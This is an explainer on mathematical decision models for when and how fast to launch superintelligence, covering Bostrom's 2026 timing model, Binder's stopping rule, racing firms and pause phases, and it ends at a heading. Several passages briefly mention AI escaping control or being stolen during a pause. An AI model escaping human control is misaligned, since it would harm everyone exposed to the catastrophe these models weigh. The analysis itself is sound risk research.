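# Decision models of when, how fast and how safely to build advanced AI

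## From whether to build AI to when, how fast and how safely

Decision models of AI development are simplified mathematical descriptions of a choice about advanced AI. Each model assigns probabilities and values to the possible results of each option, then calculates which option does best. The AI is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly any mental task that a person can, or superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human minds. Such systems could lengthen lives and speed up economic growth, but they could also cause an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.

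Public debate often treats whether to build superintelligence as a yes-or-no question, and some campaigners propose a global ban. In graded models, the decision-maker instead chooses a quantity, such as a launch date, a speed of development or a budget for safety. Economists call this quantity the choice variable. Solving the yes-or-no version first helps show why a graded choice is useful.

### Now or never

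The simplest yes-or-no model, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. In models of this kind, a launch is the moment when someone deploys the system and exposes everyone to its risk.

Without superintelligence, the average living person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). A successful launch brings medicine that holds everybody's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant rate people would live 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. If x is the probability of failure, launching is better for life expectancy when

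(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Bostrom's general version allows for other death rates and for a change in the quality of life. Write m₀ and m₁ for the yearly death rate before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ for the quality of a year of life before and after. A constant death rate m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so never launching is worth q₀/m₀ and launching now is worth (1 − x)q₁/m₁. Launching wins if

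x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀).

The 97% risk threshold is so high almost entirely because the model assumes that success would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the threshold would be 33% if success added only 20 years to life expectancy, and 67% if it also doubled the quality of life.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient who will certainly die of severe heart disease without an operation that may itself be fatal. He notes that the patient could also wait a year, when surgeons may be better at the operation. After this one model, he drops the binary choice of whether to build AI.

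Comparing only launching now with never launching can leave out a much better option, which is to launch later. If a launch today carries a 95% risk of killing everyone, it gives 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 expected years of life, against 40 for never launching, so the comparison favors launching. But if safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, then on the same assumptions about death rates, the best choice is to wait about 15.5 years. By then the risk is about 19%, and roughly a third of the people alive today have died, but the expected remaining life of someone alive today is almost 790 years.

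Considering only whether to launch now or never can also wrongly rule out launching. At a 99% risk, launching today gives 14 expected years, which is worse than never launching. With the same yearly progress on safety, however, launching in about 16 years is better than either. At a 97% risk, launching now and never launching are equally good, but both may be worse than launching later.

All of this depends on the assumed rate of a tenth a year. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

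### Where the graded question came from

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom's 2003 article "Astronomical Waste" had asked a question of degree, weighing what is lost by delaying advanced technology against the risk of catastrophe. A technologically mature civilization could support an enormous number of good lives. Each year of delay forgoes some of them, while extinction forgoes them all. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable. A year of delay then loses one billionth of the future's value, while one percentage point of extinction risk reduces its expected value by one hundredth, as much as ten million years of delay. Very long delays can therefore be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

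The same author has thus made one argument that favours great patience and another that often favours haste. They differ mainly in whose interests count. "Astronomical Waste" takes an impersonal view, which includes everyone who might exist in the future, while the 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, which includes only people who already exist.

A small extension of the now-or-never model gives a feel for how much turns on this. Suppose that humanity's survival is worth F extra life-years for each person now alive, on account of later generations, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. Launching now beats never launching if (1 − x)(1,400 + F) > 40 + F, which puts the threshold at 1,360/(1,400 + F). With F at zero this is the familiar 97%. With F at 10,000 it is 12%, and with F at 100,000 it is 1.3%. (Anyone who expects superintelligence to enlarge that future, or to protect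 it from other dangers, should put the threshold higher.)

Critics of the 2026 paper objected to this assumption. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to counting only people alive today and to giving consent no role, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter complained that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view need not be correct, but may be one part of a more plausible mixed view, and that it is worth knowing what each part implies. That seems a reasonable defence of doing the calculation. But the commenter has a point about the 97%, because even modest concern for later generations lowers it a lot.

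Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching AGI against the background dangers that accumulate while humanity waits. Binder was surprised to find that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, noted that most earlier research had tried to predict when superintelligence would arrive, as if the date were fixed, and that few people had asked which date would be best.

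Economists have studied other decisions. Charles Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024) is about how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) studied how to adopt a technology while society is still learning about its harms. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) is about how to divide computing power between safety research and other uses.

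By September 2026, people in the AI industry were also discussing when, how fast and how safely to build advanced AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this debate and ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily.

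| Choice variable | Example of a setting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date | Deploy in 15 years | Bostrom |
| Development speed | Any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) | Fudenberg and Koh |
| Safety share | Give safety research 25% of computing power instead of 5% | *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* |
| Time spent running a risky system | Run growth-boosting AI for some years, then stop | Jones |
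| Scale and conditions of deployment | Adopt slowly while evidence about harms comes in | Acemoglu and Lensman |
| Risk limit | Cap the risk of catastrophe at 1% a month per company | Gan |

### Adding up danger

Most of these models describe danger by a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The death rates m₀ and m₁ are hazard rates too. The cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over time. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month lasts for a year, so the cumulative hazard is 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is a little lower, about 11%, because the danger in December matters only if the world has survived from January to November. In general, a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H).

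The gap between the probability of catastrophe and the cumulative hazard widens at high levels of risk. A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and halving that hazard to 0.69 lowers the probability only to 50%.

A change in the speed of AI development affects state risk and step risk differently. State risk accumulates with the time spent at a given level of technology. Step risk, which some authors call transition risk, comes with each advance to a new level, however long the advance takes. McAleese, who takes the distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, counts asteroid strikes and nuclear war as state risks and the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk. Gan applies the distinction within AI development. According to Gan, a powerful model already in use creates state risk, since it has more chances to escape control the longer it runs,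 and training a stronger model with unknown properties creates step risk.

Slowing down AI development can increase the risk of catastrophe if safety does not improve in the meantime. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 75% probability of catastrophe and half of the cumulative hazard is state risk. If a developer spent twice as long at every level of capability and learned nothing about safety in the extra time, state risk would double from 0.69 to 1.39 while step risk stayed at 0.69. The total hazard would be 2.08, and the probability of catastrophe would rise to 87.5%. If the developer instead learned enough in the extra time to halve every hazard, the total would fall to 1.04 and the probability to about 65%. The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on safety progress, the rate at which research and preparation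 reduce the risk.

### Valuing later years and large gambles

Discounting means giving later benefits less weight than earlier ones. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a good year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a good year today. Bostrom models pure time preference, which is caring less about something merely because it comes later. He accounts for the chance of dying first separately, through the death rate.

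A discount rate acts like an addition to the death rate. At 3%, the 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, which lowers the now-or-never threshold from 97% to 44%. Much of the case for accepting an enormous risk therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as a year now.

Risk aversion also lowers the highest acceptable risk. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails, although the expected number of years is the same either way. A standard way to capture this is to value a life of T more years at T^(1−γ), where γ, the risk aversion coefficient, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 every year counts equally, and at higher values the value of extra years falls faster. For a choice between 40 certain years and a gamble on 1,400, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ).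 This is 93% at γ = 0.26, the value that Bostrom takes from health economics, and 83% at γ = 0.5. The acceptable risk drops towards zero as γ approaches 1. Economists also apply risk aversion to consumption, and according to Bostrom the best running time in Jones's model is highly sensitive to it.

### One decision-maker or several

Bostrom's model has a planner, an imagined single decision-maker who chooses for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since the analysis assumes someone can set the launch date when nobody has full control over it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of rival AGI developers, also includes a planner, but uses it as a benchmark to show how much worse the outcome is under competition.

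Models with several developers look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. An equilibrium can be terrible for everyone in it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies from the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the probability is about 4%. The companies race because each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. The common rule counts only the companies' own stakes and gives no weight to customers or the public. The numbers are illustrative, not forecasts, but they show that the best speed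 for a group can be far from the speed its members choose separately. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model gives no reason to expect it to slow the race.

### When the best choice is an extreme

Even when a model offers a range of options, the best choice can be at one end, such as launching at once or never. Economists call this a corner solution. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, immediate launch is best at a 1% initial risk unless safety progress is extremely fast, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the small reduction in risk. If the initial risk is 20% and halves every year, the best launch date falls between the extremes, at 2.6 years.

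If waiting brings no safety progress, the best choice is either to launch at once or never to launch. The timing model then reduces to the now-or-never model with its 97% threshold, so it is best to launch at once if the risk is 95% and never to launch if it is 99%.

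## Choosing a launch date when waiting makes AI safer

When safety research lowers the risk of a launch over time, a planner can find the best date by asking whether the benefit of waiting one more year outweighs the downside. The benefit is a safer launch. The downside in Binder's 2021 model is the chance that something else wipes out humanity in the meantime, while in Bostrom's it is the ordinary deaths of people alive today. In both models a failed launch kills everyone.

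### Binder's stopping rule

Binder's planner wants only for humanity to survive until it has an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably helps people. Until the launch, humanity faces a background extinction rate h from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and a successful launch permanently reduces that rate to zero.

Let S(t) be the probability that humanity survives to time t, and P(t) the probability that a launch at time t succeeds. The planner picks the date that makes S(t) × P(t) as large as possible. Each year of waiting shrinks S by a proportion h and raises P by a proportion P′/P, where P′ is the yearly increase in P. Waiting therefore helps as long as

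P′/P > h,

and the time to launch is when the two sides are equal. Suppose a launch today would succeed with probability 80%, and a year of research would make that 82%. P then grows by 2.5%, so the year is worth waiting unless the background extinction rate is above 2.5%.

To get a risk level out of this, Binder assumes that the launch risk x, which is 1 − P, falls at a constant proportional rate r. P then rises by rx a year, the rule becomes rx/(1 − x) = h, and the planner launches once the risk is down to

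x* = h/(h + r).

With a background rate of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, x* is about 1%. It does not depend on the starting risk, so a planner who starts at 50% waits longer than one who starts at 5%, but both launch when the risk reaches 1%. If the background rate never drops below some positive minimum, the planner should launch eventually, however dangerous the system is, because waiting forever makes extinction certain.

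Selfish actors accept higher risks than this because they replace h with their own chance of being destroyed. A government that puts its chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war at 1% a year would launch at a risk of about 9%. Binder infers that publishing a safety technique could backfire by making a launch safe enough for such a government while it is still too dangerous for humanity. But if the risk would keep falling without the technique, the government would eventually launch at 9% anyway, and a technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 8% at once makes it launch earlier and slightly more safely. The technique then does harm only if the lost time had some other use that the model leaves out, such as giving other countries a chance to talk the government out of launching.

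### Counting the deaths of people alive today

Bostrom's basic timing model replaces the extinction rate with an ordinary death rate. As in the now-or-never model, this is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The launch risk starts at p₀ and falls to p₀e^(−rt) by time t. (If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g), so a yearly fall of 10% makes r about 0.105.) The expected remaining life of someone alive today is then

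E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁.

The first term is the years that people live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

Calculus gives the best date, but the reasoning is easier to follow one year at a time. Write x for the current launch risk. For someone still alive, another year of waiting adds one year of ordinary life. It also lowers the risk by rx, which is worth rx/m₁ years. Against this, there is a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which forfeits (1 − x)/m₁ expected years. The gain equals the loss when

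1 + rx/m₁ = m₀(1 − x)/m₁,

and solving for x gives the risk at which to launch:

x* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The risk reaches this level at

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the starting risk is already below x*, launching at once is best. Because m₁ is very small, x* is very nearly m₀/(m₀ + r), which is Binder's rule with the death rate in place of the extinction rate.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. At first, each year of delay adds 1 + 0.105 × 0.5 × 1,400, or about 75 years, to expected life and takes away 0.025 × 0.5 × 1,400, or 17.5 years, so waiting is well worth it. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19% and the gain and loss from further delay are both about 28 years. Waiting until then gives an expected remaining life of about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching at once.

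If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the initial gain from waiting is about 8 years and the loss is still 17.5 years, so the planner should launch immediately, at a 50% risk. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the planner waits 3.9 years and launches at a risk of about 3%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | 16.9 years |
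| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper has 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A commenter who re-ran the model caught the slip, and the formula agrees with the commenter.)

The planner waits longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate. When progress is very slow, a year of waiting adds almost no safety, too little to justify the deaths that would occur in the meantime. When progress is very fast, the planner waits for a much lower risk but reaches it quickly. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting makes sense only if the risk falls by more than about 2.3% a year, and the longest wait is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8% a year. If the risk starts at 95%, the longest wait is about 32 years, when the risk falls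 by roughly 0.6% a year.

Several readers thought the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate a point. The figure matters a lot for the choice between launching now and never launching, but hardly affects the best launch date unless the gain is small. One reader wrongly claimed that a million or a billion years would have made immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Even with an unlimited lifespan after the launch, x* rises only from 18.6% to 19.2% in the 10% case, and the wait from 50% is still 9.1 years, because a longer life after the launch makes both dying before it and a failed launch worse. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the planner would wait 19.5 years and launch at about 6%.

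The constant death rate of 2.5% a year before launch is a more doubtful assumption. It matches the average remaining lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the near future. Bostrom gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day worldwide, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of a population of roughly eight billion. The launch rule compares this year's deaths with this year's safety gains, so it should use the current death rate. Even with a rate of 1%, which leaves some room for today's population to grow older, the planner in the 10% case should wait until the risk falls to 8%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% grows from 9.4 years to about 17. The basic model is therefore heavily biased toward launching early.

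### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds complications. A discount rate of ρ changes the launch rule to

x* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r).

A higher discount rate ρ lowers x* and delays the launch, because discounting shrinks the 1,400 years much more than the 40. This makes almost no difference if safety progress is fast, but can change the best wait by decades if it is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is zero without discounting, 3 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 29 years at 3% and 56 years at 5%.

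Some waits in these tables are absurdly long. With a 95% starting risk, a yearly fall of 0.1% and a 3% discount rate, the best wait is 784 years. That entry is better read as "never", since at the model's constant death rate about 25 of the people alive today would live to see the launch.

Life after a successful launch might also be better, as well as longer. With quality of life q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it, the rule becomes

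x* = [m₀ + ρ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)]/(m₀ + ρ + r).

A higher q₁ raises the acceptable risk, x*, and brings the launch forward, but as q₁ grows, x* approaches an upper limit of (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r). With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, that limit is 34%, so a planner who starts with a 50% risk should wait at least 3.6 years, however good life after the launch would be.

Better quality can also reverse the effect of discounting. An impatient person who expects a much better life soon wants it to start soon. Bostrom notes that the reversal happens when the difference in quality is large enough, and his formula shows how large that is. Discounting hastens the launch whenever

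q₁/q₀ > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r.

Life after the launch needs to be only 23% better if risk falls by 10% a year, but about 3.4 times as good if risk falls by 1% a year. When life after the launch is twice as good and risk falls by 10% a year from 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. If life is no better after the launch, the same increase lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5.

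Finally, Bostrom adds risk aversion, with a coefficient of 0.26. This delays the launch, because a failure takes away the next few years, which are the most valuable ones. It also produces some entries that are artifacts of the formula with no practical significance, such as a best wait of 4.2 days. The formula values only the years from today onward, and the marginal value of time is infinite at zero years, so it is always worth living a few more days before launching.

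The table below adds these changes one on top of another, for a starting risk of 50%.

| Version of the model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | no wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| And risk aversion of 0.26 | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

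The recommended wait is three or four years if safety progress is fast, and the value judgments hardly change it. If progress is slow, the recommendation depends heavily on those judgments, and reasonable people can disagree about every one of them.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date varies widely from person to person. Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By the basic formula, someone with 10 years left to live would want to launch after about four months, at a risk of 48%. Someone with 60 years left would want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk was 13%. The real gap is probably wider, because young people's deaths come mostly at the end of those 60 years, so they lose very little by waiting now. People with hard lives have more to gain from a launch, so they should want it sooner. In the version with a 3% discount rate, someone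 whose life would be twice as good after the launch should want to wait 6.7 years, while someone whose life would be ten times as good should want to wait 4.1 years.

Many people hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view strengthens the case for speed, because the old, the sick and the poor are badly off and gain most from an early launch. According to Bostrom, people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

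The old are less obviously badly off, since they have already had long lives. Bostrom answers with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 from the same genetic condition, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to the drug just from having lived less so far. Bostrom suggests that the total length of a life may be what matters, and in rich countries the young can expect longer lives than most of the old, thanks to medical progress.

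He also considers the idea that living much beyond about seventy years adds little. That would favor a much later launch, because the old would gain little from an earlier one, while the young would risk losing a full life. He rejects the idea, arguing that people undervalue long lives because old age today brings illness and loneliness. Even so, in one study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

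This argument has a gap, though, because Bostrom judges how badly off people are by the lives they would have without superintelligence, and one could just as well judge by how their lives actually turn out. The worst off would then include children who die in a failed launch, and giving them priority is a reason to wait.

### Whose interests count

All these dates depend on counting only people alive today. An impersonal planner who follows Binder's rule can wait much longer. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction each year, this planner waits about 38 years, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's basic model. Even if that chance is 1% a year, the wait is about 17 years. Binder's rule and Bostrom's model would give the same launch date only if the chance of extinction from other dangers were about 2.4% a year.

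Häggström wrote that the paper came as "a bit of a shock", because its author is known as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, and he read it as mostly in favor of rushing ahead. That reading is fair when the starting risk is low or safety progress is very slow. But the basic model gives a nine-year wait for a planner who thinks the risk is 50% and falling by a tenth each year.

The longest argument about this took place in the comments on the paper on LessWrong, an online forum. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that a count of life-years leaves out ordinary people's wishes that their children be happy, that the world not end, and that they live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors a later launch but concern for parents favors an earlier one, and that AI could help people understand the world. He said the wish for the world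 not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside and might never write.

That last answer is a large concession. The wish that humanity should go on is a wish of people alive today, so even a person-affecting view can count it if it counts what people want as well as how long they live. Another commenter calculated how long a modest version of this wish would delay the launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for people alive today is after 8 months, which gives them about 1,120 years of expected life. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years. By then the risk is about 6% instead of 19%, and they still expect more than 1,000 years. In every case the commenter checked, a sacrifice of this size delayed the launch by at least four years. A small sacrifice allows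 a long delay in this model because expected life falls only slowly after the best date.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the person-affecting view would have led earlier generations to bet everything on a faint hope of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago as a result. With no safety progress, the model favors any gamble on 1,400 years of life that has more than about a 3% chance of working. If people in the Middle Ages had taken a gamble with odds that low, humanity would almost certainly be extinct now.

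Bostrom answered that governments, too, care mostly about the people they already govern. They spend far more on current citizens than on storing nuclear waste or limiting climate change, and they leave debts to their successors. Habryka agreed that governments do not weigh future people equally, but said that this is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive lives happily until they die. He is right that the two attitudes are very different, and the model depends on the second.

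Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says the launch risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that, under the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children.

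Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. He added that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the consequences are the same. If he is right, the calculation can be correct without yet giving anyone a reason to launch on the date it produces.

The non-identity problem is a long-standing philosophical objection to person-affecting views. As Elliott explains in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, these views seem to permit creating someone with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful life. A growing number of philosophers accept that conclusion, and others have built versions of the view that avoid it, but Elliott argues that both groups still face a dilemma.

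If the planned wait is nine years, a child born in year five does not count in today's calculation, although a failed launch would kill that child too. A planner who redid the calculation just before the launch would have to count everyone born since. These people have long lives ahead of them, so the planner would probably want to wait somewhat longer than originally planned. The delays would still end as long as safety keeps improving, because the rule sets a level of risk for launching and each year of progress brings that level closer. This answers one commenter's worry that the model would call for another three years of delay every time someone ran it.

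### Slower aging and uncertain safety progress

The model also assumes that only superintelligence can greatly lengthen lives. If medicine did so first, people would lose less by waiting. Halving the death rate before launch would lower the acceptable risk in the 10% case from 19% to 10%, and lengthen the wait to about 15 years if the risk starts at 50%. If medicine lowered the death rate to m₁, x* would be zero and longer life would never be a reason to take the risk, though better quality of life still might be.

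Bostrom recognizes this. If people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence at a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today. One commenter complained that he never says how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in detail. Others suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a later launch, but he gave no probabilities. He noted that research on aging has been slow and that almost nobody signs up for cryonics, even though he sees a fair chance that present methods already preserve people well enough. The complaint seems justified, because a decent chance of slower aging within twenty or thirty years would change the best launch date more than most of the paper's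 refinements.

The model's weakest assumption is the rate of safety progress. Depending on that rate, a planner facing a 50% starting risk should launch today or wait for most of a decade, and the model takes both the rate and the starting risk as given. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

Suppose the starting risk is 50% and the planner waits 9.4 years, expecting the risk to fall by 10% a year. If it falls by only 1% a year, expected life is about 610 years, compared with 700 if the planner had launched at once. Now suppose the planner expects a 1% fall and launches at once, but the risk would have fallen by 10% a year. Expected life is then 700 years, compared with 910 if the planner had waited. In this example, wrongly launching loses more than twice as many years of expected life as wrongly waiting. A planner who waits can also change course after a year or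 two if safety is not improving, which is no longer possible after a launch.

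## Pausing before or after the capability exists

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, although the single-date models treat it as if a planner could. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into two phases. Phase 1 is the time until someone has an AGI system ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having that system and deploying it at scale.

The split matters because a year of safety research may achieve more in one phase than in the other. During Phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems and work on theory, but they don't know how the eventual system will be built. Bostrom therefore assumes moderate progress, with the launch risk falling by 5% or 10% a year. Once the system exists, researchers can test it under controlled conditions, raise its capabilities slowly while watching for failures, and use it to speed up their research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at first,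 which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns.

| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Bostrom's reason | Risk at the end, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 0.3 years | 70% | Researchers can finally work on the real system | 35% |
| Fast | 1 year | 25% | The easiest fixes are done, but the system and AI tools still help | 26% |
| Medium | 5 years | 5% or 10% | Access to the system roughly makes up for the lack of easy problems | 20% or 15% |
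| Slow | No end | 2% | Only fundamental research and new designs remain | Keeps falling slowly |

The launch risk is p₀e^(−R), where p₀ is the risk of launching today and R is the sum of each stage's continuous rate r times the years spent in it. The burst cuts risk at a rate of 70% a year but lasts under four months, so it removes about 30% of the risk.

### How long to pause

Bostrom calculates the best pause length in eight scenarios, assuming a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after the launch, and a risk aversion coefficient of 0.26. The system arrives in 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year in both Phase 1 and the medium stage of the pause. The percentages at the top of the table are the risk from launching today, so in most rows the risk has already fallen by the time the pause begins.

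| System arrives in | Moderate rate | 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0 years | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 5 years | 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 years | 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
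| 10 years | 10% | none | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | 5% | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | 10% | none | none | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

In all eight scenarios, launching as soon as the system exists is best if the starting risk is 1%. At higher starting risks a short pause is usually best, and even at 99% the best pause never exceeds 6.3 years.

Of the 44 pauses in Bostrom's full table, 32 last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the times when one stage ends and the next begins. This follows from the launch rule in the single-phase model: the faster safety improves, the lower the risk must be before launching is better than waiting. With Bostrom's discounting and quality of life, the acceptable risk is about 3% in the very fast stage, 12% in the fast stage and 37% in a medium stage of 5% a year. Risk aversion lowers the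 last two to roughly 10% and 31%. A planner who starts at 50% enters the fast stage with a risk of 35%, far too high to launch, and leaves it with 26%. Progress then slows, which raises the acceptable risk to 31% with risk aversion, and launching becomes the best choice.

The recommended pause of 1.3 years therefore mostly reflects the assumed length of the fast stage. If that stage lasted three years, the same planner would pause for 3.3 years, and there is no data on how long the stage would last.

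### Hurrying through Phase 1

Bostrom also lets the planner shorten Phase 1. Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then. If the arrival date is fixed, the planner pauses for 1.3 years after the system arrives and launches 6.3 years from now, at a risk of 20%. If the planner can get the system immediately, it is better to take it now, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of 26%. Launching five years earlier adds six percentage points of risk, but about 12% of the people now alive would die in those five years at the model's death rate.

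The result is more extreme when the system is further away. If the system would normally take 20 years to build, the planner with a 50% starting risk still wants to launch it 1.3 years from now. At a starting risk of 95%, the best launch date is ten years from now, and the system has to exist by year nine for the planner to get the whole burst.

The burst gives the planner a reason to want the system early, even when it should not be launched early. Apart from the burst, it makes little difference whether the system exists yet, because a year of medium progress during the pause removes the same share of risk as a year of Phase 1.

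Skipping all five years also depends on the model's inflated death rate of 2.5% a year. With a rate of 1% and everything else unchanged, the best launch date in the five-year example moves from 1.3 to about 5.6 years from now. The planner then needs the system only about eight months ahead of schedule, which is a much weaker case for acceleration than Bostrom's table suggests.

### If the death rate changes during the pause

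Systems close to AGI could change the death rate before anyone launches the full system. Bostrom thinks a sudden change would more likely be an increase, caused by new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones or a major war. Medical breakthroughs would lower the death rate more slowly, since new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people.

The next table shows the best pause when the system exists today and the medium stage brings 5% a year. In the normal case, the death rate stays at 1/40 a year. In the other cases, it either doubles to 1/20 or drops to 1/1,400, the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch.

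| Death rate during the pause | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1/20 | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.0 years |
| 1/1,400 | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 24.7 years |
| 1/1,400, with a 1.5% discount rate | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years | 41.2 years |

When death rates are very low, the main remaining reason to hurry is impatience for a better life, so halving the discount rate makes the pause much longer.

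The basic model leaves out the chance that the system escapes or someone steals it during the pause. This seems a serious omission, but readers can use the row for 1/20 to estimate the effect of this danger. Because the model counts only the life-years of people alive today, doubling the death rate has the same effect as adding a 2.5% yearly chance that the undeployed system kills everyone. Even with that danger, a planner who starts at 50% should pause for 1.3 years. Someone who also cares about future generations would find a 2.5% yearly chance of extinction much more alarming.

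### Letting test results decide

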